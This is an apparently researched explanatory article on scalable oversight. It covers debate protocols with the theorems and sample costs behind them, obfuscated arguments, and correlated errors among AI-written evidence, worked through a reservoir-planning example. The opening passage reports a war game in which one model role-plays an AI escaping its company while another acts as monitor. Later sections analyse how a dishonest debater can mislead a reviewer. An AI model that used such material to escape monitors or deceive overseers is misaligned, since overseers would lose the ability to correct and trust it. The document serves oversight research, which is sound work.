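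Each debate lasted three rounds, and a third model judged it. In the war game, one model played an AI system at a fictional company called OpenMind and tried to escape, while another played the monitor that had to stop it. Each simulated month, each player sent a list of five actions to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which combined the two lists into one story and told each player what that player could see. After five months, the narrator decided whether the AI system had escaped. The researchers ran 50 war games for each pair of models.

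They then fitted lines to the results and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. The calculation allowed for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% for the war game.

This is not strong evidence that arguments are easier to oversee than plans, because the chance of winning at random differs between the games. A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Random players almost never win the other games, so 9.4% may be a greater improvement on chance. Ability also affected oversight similarly in debate and the other games. More capable models made better overseers, while more capable opponents did about as well as weaker ones.

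The war game also never gave the monitor a finished plan to review, with a list of world states and their probabilities, and the monitor had to act at the same time as its opponent. The narrator's habits may have influenced the results too. It kept inventing a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts and whom the AI player tried to manipulate. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A fair comparison would give the same reviewer an argument and a contingent plan about the same reservoir, each with a known correct verdict, and adjust both scores for guessing.

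### Judgement calls and shared errors

Splitting up the problem may still leave the reviewer with questions that have no clear test. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for a good answer. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is judging how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to the safety of another. Experts may disagree about that even if they accept every measurement.

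Similarly, if the local rainfall record for the reservoir is short, Alice might add the record from the next valley. The reviewer can check that she copied it correctly, but has to judge whether the two valleys are similar enough. Bowkis and colleagues think that splitting up a problem is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of the research they are concerned with.

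They also warn that separate pieces of evidence may share the same error. In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers that each support the conclusion that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how such systems behave, they can all be mistaken. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if none of them misreports its results.

For the reservoir, suppose ten AI-written studies each estimate the probability of an extreme storm, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten has a typical error of 0.01/√10 ≈ 0.0032. That is smaller than the gap of about 0.0041 between Alice's figure and the one at which the verdict changes. But suppose half the variance of each error comes from something they share, such as the same faulty rain gauge. The typical error of the average is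 then

0.01 × √(0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 0.0074.

A thousand such studies would only reduce it to about 0.0071. The reviewer would learn more by examining the rain gauge.

Shared errors also make a critic's silence weaker evidence. Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of overlooking the landslide. Three independent critics would all miss it with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, but three copies of the same AI system might well all miss it almost 30% of the time. If Alice runs on that system too, she may leave the landslide off her list for the same reason that Bob never mentions it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be more correlated than human researchers' errors, because the systems can share training data and even weights. They propose testing AI agents on sets of related events, to see whether the agents can combine probabilities correctly when one mistaken assumption affects several of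 those probabilities.

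## Settling a disputed probability by sampling

A single observation of the weather cannot show whether extreme storms have a probability of 1% or 3%, but many observations could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this idea in a second debate protocol from 2023, designed for calculations that involve chance. It is the strongest reply to the objection that debate works only when every step has one right answer. In this version, each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes" from the oracle, which answers independently each time the question is asked.

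### Drawing each step with a shared random number

The new protocol stops Alice from choosing the weather in a simulation, as she did when she reported 30 dry days in a row. Alice claims that a program will output "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. They then go through the program one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step is a "yes" (here, rain), given the results so far.
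2. Each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. The copies cannot communicate, so neither can adjust its number to the other's.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the step is a "yes". Otherwise it is a "no".
5. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it.

Suppose Alice states 0.5 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below 0.5, so it rains that day. If at least one debater picks its number at random, the result is random too, whatever the other does. Thirty dry days in a row would then be as rare in a debate as in the weather model.

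Alice can still lie about the probability. If she gives rain a probability of 0.01 each day, a long dry spell follows naturally from her false figure. Bob can respond by stopping the debate on one of those days. The reviewer then samples that day's weather many times, keeping the earlier days as they were, and compares the share of rainy results with Alice's 0.01. She loses if the two are too far apart and wins if they are close. If Bob never stops the debate, the program's last step decides the winner.

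The reviewer therefore still examines only one step at most, as in the protocol for fixed answers, but has to examine it many times.

### How small errors add up

Sampling gives only an approximate probability, so the reviewer has to tolerate small errors, which can add up to a large one over a long calculation. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If the probability of each "yes" drops from 1 to 0.999, the probability that the program outputs "yes" drops from 1 to 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37. In general, errors of about 1/T at each of T steps can change the result by an amount that does not shrink as T grows.

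Other programs are much less sensitive. If a program picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and outputs its answer, errors of 0.001 in every probability change the result by at most 0.001.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K, the Lipschitz constant. Let M be the program, O the oracle, and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if

max over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

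Here x is an input to the program, z is a question to the oracle, and 1 means "yes". The right-hand side contains the largest error in any one answer's probability, and K limits how much the program can magnify it. Any K above 1 is enough for the program that picks one question, but K has to be more than 630 for the program that needs 1,000 "yes" answers.

A long conjunction is among the worst cases for debate when the answers to its claims involve chance, even though it is ideal when those answers are fixed.

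### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 covers programs that output "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. If Alice is right and follows the protocol, she wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent (completeness). If she is wrong and Bob follows the protocol, she wins with probability at most 2/5, however much computing power she has (soundness). The reviewer asks the oracle on the order of K² questions, and the honest debater does on the order of K²T log T work.

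If each debate has a 3/5 chance of reaching the right verdict, the reviewer can get a more reliable answer by running the debate several times and taking the majority verdict. With 101 independent debates, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Irving (2023) explains in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that the theorem's fractions are probabilities of success, which only have to be above 1/2.

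Without debaters, a reviewer who ran the program once would ask up to T questions. The debate therefore saves questions only if K² is much smaller than T. For a program with a million steps, the saving disappears once K reaches about 1,000, even before counting constant factors.

Those constants are large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. If every probability Alice states is within 1/d of the truth, the program's final probability changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. When K = 1, d is 150 and the protocol uses the following figures.

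| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that an honest Alice should stay within | 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the reviewer rules against Alice | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Samples the reviewer draws | 192 × d² × ln 100 | About 19.9 million |

Bob waits for a wider gap than the reviewer's tolerance because the reviewer's estimate will also be slightly off. The sample size comes from a general bound. The chance that the average of N samples misses the true probability by s or more is below 2e^(−s²N/3). Setting s to 1/1,200 and this bound to 2% gives N = 3 × 1,200² × ln 100, or about 19.9 million samples.

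The errors also explain the theorem's fractions. If Alice's claim is true, she starts with a probability of 2/3. Inaccurate probabilities can lower this by 1/150, and two allowances of 2% for unlucky samples reduce it further to about 0.63, which is above 3/5. If her claim is false, she starts with at most 1/3, and the allowances for error raise this to at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The figure of 20 million keeps the proof simple, and a reviewer could ask far fewer people. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives about 3.3 million samples for the same accuracy, and accepting a wider tolerance would lower the number further. A version of the proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient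 debate formalization*, the documentation for that version, the Lean proof establishes that the protocol gives the right answer but does not cover the memory it uses, and it counts only oracle questions as time. It also defines K for one input at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Whichever constants are used, the number of samples grows with K², so a program that is ten times as sensitive needs a hundred times as many.

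The honest debaters need even more samples, because they have to estimate every step. For K = 1 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives each of them about 50 million samples per step. They use what they learned in training to predict what people would answer, rather than asking people.

### A plan as a witness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply the protocol to plans. They consider it especially important for safety to handle cases in which an AI system proposes a plan and then argues at length that it will have the desired result. They model the plan as a witness, a proposed solution that a program can check. Alice writes the witness for the program M to check, and the two debaters go through M with the same protocol. Theorem 7.2 gives this version the same guarantee, with on the order of K² questions for the reviewer, completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. It limits the honest debaters' work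 as before once they have the witness, but does not limit the work of finding a good plan.

Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher could write the plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones:

- search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students;
- leave out any with clear flaws in their methods;
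- keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks;
- combine the results statistically and look for reasons why they differ.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the same research, explains that this plan is itself the program and the published studies are its input. Alternatively, the researcher could just ask the question and let Alice write the plan. Her plan, with a justification for each step, is then the witness, and the program checks every step and carries out the plan.

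Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob stops the debate there, and the reviewer sends the study to human raters. Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4. With a tolerance of 1/600, that share would have to be between 74.8% and 75.2%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, about 300 raters would give a reasonable test.

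In practice, K also reflects how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the probabilities. If the meta-analysis combines 200 similar trials, a small change in the probability of including any one of them will hardly affect the conclusion, but small errors could reverse a conclusion that depends on every one of a long series of judgements.

The caffeine plan is well suited to this treatment. It consists of searches, judgements and calculations, so the debaters can carry it out in full during the debate, and nobody is harmed if they do it badly. The disputed probabilities concern what people would say about a document, and the reviewer can show it to as many people as necessary.

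### A season nobody can redraw

In the reservoir case, Bob stops the debate when Alice says that an extreme storm has a probability of 0.01 this season. Under the protocol, the reviewer must then draw this season's worst storm repeatedly under the same conditions. The theorem assumes repeated, independent answers, which the reviewer cannot get because the season will happen only once.

The reviewer can still put the question to people, but the share who answer "yes" is not the probability of the event. Suppose 1,000 hydrologists all believe that an extreme storm has a 3% probability of coming this season. If the reviewer asks whether one will come, they all answer "no" because they think it very unlikely, so the share of "yes" answers is 0%. If the reviewer asks whether the probability is above 1.41%, the share is 100%. Neither figure is 3%, and even 3% is only what the hydrologists believe.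 An honest Alice would predict their answers correctly and win the debate, but her win would not show how often valleys flood.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) called for assumptions about people that experiments can verify, to handle errors by human judges. In a comment, Wei Dai doubted that experiments could establish how much human error to assume, because many of the questions have no known right answer to compare with people's judgements. The question of how often extreme storms occur does have a right answer, but a reviewer would have to wait a long time to learn it.

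The length of the wait follows from a standard calculation. If an event has probability p, its frequency in n independent observations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical size of the difference between that frequency and p. Suppose Alice is right that p is 0.01. The verdict changes at about 0.0141, and a common rule is to ask for a gap of two standard errors. Then

n = 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.00414² ≈ 2,300.

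In 2,300 seasons, the reviewer would expect 23 extreme storms if the probability is 1% and between 32 and 33 if it is at the threshold. With one observation per season, the record would have to cover about 2,300 years in which the climate stayed the same. Telling Alice's 1% from Bob's 3% takes fewer seasons, but still about 290 if Bob is right.

Records from other places could shorten the wait. Forty-six valleys, each with 50 years of records, supply 46 × 50 = 2,300 seasons. But if all 46 gauges are in the same valley, they record the same storms and supply only about 50 independent seasons. Separate valleys may also share weather. If the records of every two valleys have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,300 seasons contain about as much information as 700 independent ones.

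A better defence of the protocol is that the human answers are meant mainly for training. After training, Alice and Bob debate without human feedback, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Systems that have learned to state accurate probabilities on questions the reviewer can repeat might also do so for storms. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers a disputed step only if the reviewer can sample that step.

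### Why a narrow margin removes the saving

Even if the reviewer could resample the season, the debate would save little work here, because the verdict depends on a small difference in probability.

Theorem 6.2 requires a program that outputs "yes" with a probability above 2/3 when the plan is better and below 1/3 when it is worse. To be right both when the disputed probability is 1% and when it is just above 1.41%, the program must change its probability of outputting "yes" by at least 1/3 in response to a difference of about 0.0041, so its K must be more than 80. With K = 80, the paper's formula gives about 127 billion samples, compared with 2,300 seasons for a direct estimate at two standard errors.

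Better constants would not solve the problem. An obvious program draws T seasons, counts the extreme storms, and outputs "yes" if there are few enough. Near the threshold, its K grows in proportion to the square root of T, which is just fast enough to cancel the theorem's saving. This makes sense because the program repeats the same query T times, and no season matters more than the others. Bob therefore can't save the reviewer work by pointing to the one claim that matters, as he can in a conjunction with fixed answers.

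### How far an untrusted helper can reduce the sampling

A separate branch of complexity theory studies how many samples a checker needs when a powerful but untrusted prover claims to know the whole distribution. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur started this work in 2018, and Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum developed it further. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes their model. The checker can draw samples from the unknown distribution and question the prover. It must then decide whether the distribution is close to having a certain property or far from having it, in total variation distance.

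A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples a checker needs. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) compares the number needed with and without a prover for a distribution over N outcomes. A checker working alone needs roughly N samples to estimate how many outcomes can occur, how evenly the probability is spread, or how far the distribution is from uniform. Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that a checker with a prover needs only about √N. The method takes two messages, and the checker keeps its random choices secret from the prover. For 1,048,576 outcomes, this reduces the number of samples from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors and the accuracy required.

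The reservoir table has only three outcomes, so this method would save almost nothing. These properties are also label-invariant, meaning that they stay the same if the outcomes swap probabilities, but expected loss can change. If light storms had a probability of 0.01 and extreme storms 0.90, the probability would be spread just as evenly, but the proposed rule would lose about 901 units a season instead of 10.9. Herman and Rothblum have since studied properties that are not label-invariant. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) lists their 2024 paper on general properties and a 2025 paper that covers verifying "any (reasonable)" property and gives guarantees against provers with limited computing power.

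In all of this work, the checker still draws samples of its own. Questioning the debaters, however skillfully, could not replace the 2,300 seasons. Suppose the true probability is 1.41% and Alice wants the reviewer to believe 1%. She can answer every question as an honest Alice would if it were 1%. If the true probability is instead 1%, a dishonest Bob can answer as an honest Bob would if it were 1.41%. The reviewer then hears the same debate in both cases and can tell them apart only by drawing samples. The debaters can help by pointing to genuine records that the reviewer did not know about, but those records are also samples.

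A helper can take over other parts of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* treats drawing a sample and evaluating a function on it as separate tasks that require different amounts of work. For the reservoir, drawing a sample means finding out what storm a season brought, and evaluating it means calculating what the proposed rule would have lost in that storm, which may take engineers days. In related protocols, the prover does such work and the checker compares some of the answers with examples the checker already knows. Alice could therefore calculate the losses for thousands of past storms while the reviewer checked a few, but the reviewer would still need to find out what storms had occurred.

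### Where sampling works

The number of samples needed depends on the probability and its margin from the limit, not on how many branches the plan has. This makes sampling useful for the plan with 1,048,576 equally likely states and a 2% failure limit. A reviewer can draw a state by tossing a coin for each of its twenty yes-or-no uncertainties, then follow the plan through that state. If the plan fails in 1% of states, about 400 draws are enough to separate this from 2% by two standard errors. If it fails in 1.99%, the reviewer would need about 7.8 million draws, and checking every state would be quicker.

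That example takes the probability of every state as given. To estimate an unknown probability by sampling, the reviewer needs a process that repeats, as parts of the reservoir plan do. The verdict on the plan changes if the operators misread more than about one extreme storm in ten, and they can practise on forecasts from past storms elsewhere. If their true rate is one in five, about 64 independent drills would distinguish it from one in ten by two standard errors. The drills have to resemble a real emergency, and the operators must not recognise the storms. The gates are easier to test, because the staff can open and close them every week.

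Historical records work well for events that happen often. A forecasting office that issues a warning every few days builds up hundreds of cases in a few years, so the reviewer can check a claim that 95% of its warnings arrive in time. The reviewer could also treat a computer weather model as a formal model of the valley and simulate as many seasons as necessary. If Bob disputes a step in a simulated season, the reviewer can rerun that day from the same starting point with new random numbers. The reviewer can then estimate from the samples how common extreme storms are in the model.

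The reviewer might also make a rare event easier to sample by splitting it into more common ones. Suppose the inflow is extreme only if very heavy rain falls on saturated ground, and each condition occurs in one season out of ten. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Estimating the two separately would take about 420 seasons instead of 2,300 for the same accuracy. But the same wet winters might cause both. The probability of an extreme inflow could then be as high as 10%, even if both estimates were exactly right.

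## Giving subclaims probabilities instead of verdicts

Every debate so far has relied on Bob to know where Alice's argument goes wrong. Sometimes he knows only that it goes wrong somewhere, but he can still estimate how likely each part is to be false. A newer form of debate lets him win by estimating these probabilities well.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 89. She can stop at 89 because a number that is not prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 89.7. Bob can try the numbers in turn, find 83, and dispute the second range. But if Alice makes the same kind of argument about the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody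 knows a fast way to find those primes, and RSA encryption relies on this. Both debaters can still use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number is not prime, so they know that one of Alice's ranges contains a factor, but not which one.

In an ordinary debate, Bob has to pick a range anyway. Alice divides it into smaller ranges, he picks again, and he almost certainly ends at a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins with a false claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments also arose naturally in Beth Barnes's earlier experiments with debate.

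The 2023 protocol for long calculations avoids the problem, but only by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument. If she had written a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works.

### How the new protocol works

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer chooses what to dispute. He gives probabilities, and Alice has to say where they are wrong. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that debaters state their confidence in each point. Here the stated confidence determines the score:

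1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. Alice scores according to whether the claim would be true under that combination.
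5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. At the last level, the reviewer judges the claim directly, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let v be 1 if the draw or the reviewer makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice receives

w × a × (v − p),

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The weight w grows by a factor ρ each round and reaches 1 in the last. The number ρ measures how much an argument magnifies errors in its subclaims. For an argument that needs three true subclaims, it is 3.

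In this example, the reviewer can check all three subclaims of the spillway argument, c1, c2 and c3. Alice first receives a bonus of 1/9 if a random draw using Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer. The split then has a weight of 1/3, and the reviewer's check has a weight of 1. If the argument is sound and Alice is honest, her average scores are as follows.

| What Bob does | Opening bonus | After the split | Reviewer's check | Alice's total |
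|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true claims a probability of 1 throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Gives the argument 0.4 and each subclaim 0.8 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| Gives the argument 0.4 and each subclaim 1 | 0.044 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.244 |

In the second row, Bob says that each subclaim has a 20% chance of being false and that no two are false together, so all three hold with probability 0.4. His figures are consistent with each other, but the reviewer checks a subclaim and finds that he cast doubt on a true one. In the third row, he is honest about the subclaims, but his figures for them are inconsistent with his opening probability. In both cases, he loses more by lying than he gains.

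Suppose that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and Alice says that the argument holds. Bob gives the argument a probability of 0 and each subclaim 2/3. Alice gets no bonus, and Bob's figures are consistent. If she picks a subclaim and says "too low", she gains 1/3 two times in three and loses 2/3 one time in three, so her average gain is 0. It is also 0 if she says "too high". In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice would win two times in three.

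The result changes if Alice knows that c3 is false. She can pick it, say that Bob's 2/3 is too high, and earn 2/3 when the reviewer checks, which is more than an honest Alice earns from a sound argument. A commenter asked about this situation under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version of the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters must have similar abilities and that Bob should be able to look at Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is much stronger, he expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. A reviewer who uses this method on a very capable planner therefore needs an estimator of similar ability.

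### What honest and dishonest provers earn

The main theorem has two parts. Completeness says that an honest Alice earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she knows the right answer to every subclaim. Here d is the number of times the debaters split a claim on the way to the reviewer's check. In the spillway example, d is 1, so the guarantee is 1/9.

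Soundness limits what Alice can earn by lying. For any strategy she uses, some Bob can keep her average score to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. With ρ = 3 and one split, an Alice who is right on 70% of questions earns at most about 0.078 plus η, while one who is always right can earn 0.111.

Only completeness requires stability. In an unstable argument, Bob can hide a large lie about the main claim in small lies about the subclaims. Suppose all 243 claims at the bottom of the earlier five-level tree are true, as the main claim requires. The reviewer sets the weights for ρ = 1.5, which is too low for this tree. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and divides his doubt equally among the subclaims at every level. When Alice reaches a claim at the bottom, he gives it a probability of 242/243.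 His probabilities are consistent at every level, and the reviewer's check earns Alice only 1/243, or about 0.004. An honest Alice with a stable argument would have earned at least (1/1.5)^6 ≈ 0.088, so the reviewer rejects her argument even though it is sound.

The soundness proof only requires Bob to have probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, as in the example with one unknown false subclaim, so her argument does not have to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such probabilities exist by starting with equal ones and correcting them whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the right answers. The number of corrections limits how complicated Bob has to be. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it uses the right answers, so training still has to find the Bob that the proof shows to exist.

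Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in a split, because he must give a probability to every combination. For q subclaims, the bound on his work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. Alice therefore has to make many small splits instead of one large one.

Both parts of the theorem concern averages, so they do not guarantee that the reviewer will reach the right verdict in a particular debate. If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice's strategy is nearly the best she can commit to, given that Bob will respond to it, she answers almost all questions correctly. The developers can check whether this has happened by watching her average score, which stays below a known threshold if she cannot find stable arguments that she knows to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times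 for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

### How much an argument magnifies errors

Stability has an exact definition. Suppose each subclaim has the wrong answer with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the answer to the claim above changes with probability at most

ρ × ε,

for every ε above 0 and however the errors are related to each other. Two subclaims may always be wrong together, for example, or never.

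The figures below follow from the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who do not work out these cases themselves. They assume three true subclaims and ε = 0.1. The definition covers yes-or-no answers, so for the average, the program picks one of the three subclaims at random and gives that subclaim's answer.

| How the subclaims combine | Change if errors are independent | Largest possible change | Smallest ρ |
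|---|---|---|---|
| All three must be true | 0.271 | 0.3 | 3 |
| At least two must be true | 0.028 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Average with fixed, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One true subclaim is enough | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

A conjunction is wrong most often when its subclaims are never wrong together, because each error then makes the conclusion wrong on a separate occasion. In the worst case for the majority vote, each of the three pairs of subclaims is wrong together 5% of the time, on separate occasions. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

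The difference between the two columns of changes matters because the first version of the paper, from June 2025, used a definition that corresponds to independent errors. That definition limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. If the permitted change is half of ε, or 0.05, a majority vote passes with a change of 0.028 and a conjunction of three fails with a change of 0.271. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that this definition had caused an error in their main theorem and replaced it with the one above.

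Under the corrected definition, the majority vote can change by 0.15, which is worse than the average. No argument that depends on its subclaims can have a ρ below 1, because the subclaims needed to overturn the conclusion might, with probability ε, all be wrong at once.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the first version of the protocol but objected to its stability condition, which excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. These are the arguments that suit ordinary debate best. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original account of obfuscated arguments, and Irving agreed that it should not greatly change people's view of the problem.

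Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked why it should not. The new result seemed to show that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, since Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. A reviewer can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws away long, honest arguments, which are hard to tell apart from obfuscated ones.

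The corrected definition makes her objection a matter of degree. A conjunction of q true subclaims has ρ = q, so the theorem still covers it, but an honest Alice's guaranteed score shrinks by a factor of q with every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training with the new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. An ordinary debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random needs about q^d. For the five-level conjunction, both figures are 3^5 = 243, so the new protocol does not reduce the number of debates. If each split were instead a majority vote among three true subclaims, ρ would be 1.5 and ρ^d would be only 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6.

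It is unknown whether people can find stable arguments for most questions. Barnes suggested that her human debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters would know where the flaw was if an argument had one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma is right, so a long proof may be safe to trust even though one mistake would ruin it.

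Besides stability, Irving required that the argument be compact and that Alice know the answers to her subclaims. If she didn't have to know them, she could rewrite a question in an algebraic form that spreads its answer over a huge number of related calculations. This would create plenty of evidence, but she might be unable to do the calculations herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

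### Averages over world states

A weighted plan might seem to suit the new protocol better than a long argument. An average with fixed weights has ρ = 1, so it passes on errors in its branches without magnifying them. If the claim that each branch succeeds is wrong with probability at most 0.1, the plan's estimated probability of success is off by at most 0.1, however many branches it has. By contrast, a conjunction of ten true claims with the same error rate could be wrong with probability 1.

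But a plan's weights are its branch probabilities, which are also claims. Suppose Alice's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.02, as they do if Bob is right about the storms. This error adds to the error in the branch assessments, so the plan's probability of success could be off by as much as 0.12. Having Bob assess more branches does not reduce the error from the weights.

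The reviewer also has to turn the average into a verdict, and the verdict can be much less stable than the average. In the earlier example, two-thirds of published papers support a claim, and errors in a quarter of those papers are enough to remove the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that ρ = 4 in such a case, because an error rate of 1/4 can reverse the verdict with certainty.

The same method gives a much higher ρ for a plan that fails in 1% of 1,048,576 equally likely states when the limit is 2%. To reverse the verdict, errors have to turn another 1% of all states into failures. That is about one in 99 of the states where the plan succeeds, so ρ is about 99. If the limit were 50%, ρ would be about 2.

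Alice cannot put a million states into one split, because Bob would have to consider every combination of successes and failures. She could instead halve the set of states twenty times, each time giving an upper limit on failures in each half. Both limits have to hold, so each split is a conjunction of two claims with ρ = 2. Training would then need on the order of 2^20 debates, about one for each state, whereas about 400 random draws would distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. Another way of dividing the states might be more stable, but Alice would have to find it.

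The protocol has a more basic difficulty with the reservoir. Alice's case depends on the claim that an extreme storm has a probability of at most 1.35%. Bob might give this claim a probability of 0.4, which measures his confidence in the claim, not the chance of a storm. The protocol tests his 0.4 against the reviewer's yes-or-no answer, so it needs a reviewer who can tell whether the claim is true. Its guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to know the answer. If the records cannot settle whether the storm's probability is 1% or 3%, she does not know the answer, and the theorem does not guarantee her a score.

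### Evidence that fails together

Alice could try to make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving described a theorem from the paper's first version that did this with majority votes, following John von Neumann's method for correcting errors. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each claim at the bottom of the tree, Alice can make the argument stable by replacing single claims with majorities. The main text of the revised paper no longer includes this theorem.

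The repair's weak point was always that someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. Asking about each piece separately does not help, because two pieces can each be reliable most of the time and still fail on the same occasions.

The unreviewed forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes an extreme case. Its author does not work on debate and says nobody who does has checked the argument. In the post's construction, all the evidence for a claim shares a blind spot, such as an assumption that may be false, and every piece is wrong whenever the assumption fails. Suppose there are five pieces, each wrong with probability 1%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If they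 share a blind spot, the majority is wrong once in 100, and adding more pieces does not lower that rate. A reviewer who checks the pieces one at a time sees the same 1% error rate in both cases.

The post criticizes the theorem from the first version, but it also helps explain the corrected definition, which allows errors to be related in any way and so already covers a shared blind spot. The definition also covers a slightly worse case, in which errors always occur in exactly three of the five pieces at once, and every combination of three is possible. Each piece can then have an error rate of 1% while the majority is wrong in about 1.7% of cases.

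Branch probabilities are especially likely to be wrong together. They must add up to 1, so an error in one requires an error in at least one other, and a planner may take all of them from the same forecast. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks Alice's and Bob's sets of probabilities are equally likely to be right. Five studies each have a 75% chance of identifying the right set, and the reviewer learns only that most of them favour Alice's.

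| How the studies are related | Chance that Bob is right | Expected loss of the proposed rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 10% | About 12.9 | Accept |
| All based on the same forecast | 25% | About 15.9 | Reject |

The expected loss here is an average of 10.9 and 30.7, weighted by the chance that each debater is right. The majority of the five studies is wrong about 10% of the time if the studies are independent, and 25% of the time if they all share the errors of one forecast.

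As a partial defence, the post proposes that a reviewer audit many past debates to estimate how often pieces of evidence from the same prover fail together, and refuse to rely on majority votes if the correlation is too high. With a correlation of even 0.01 between every two pieces, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. But the audit needs a long record of cases with known answers, and a prover could behave well until the reviewer trusts it.

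### Questions that get no answer

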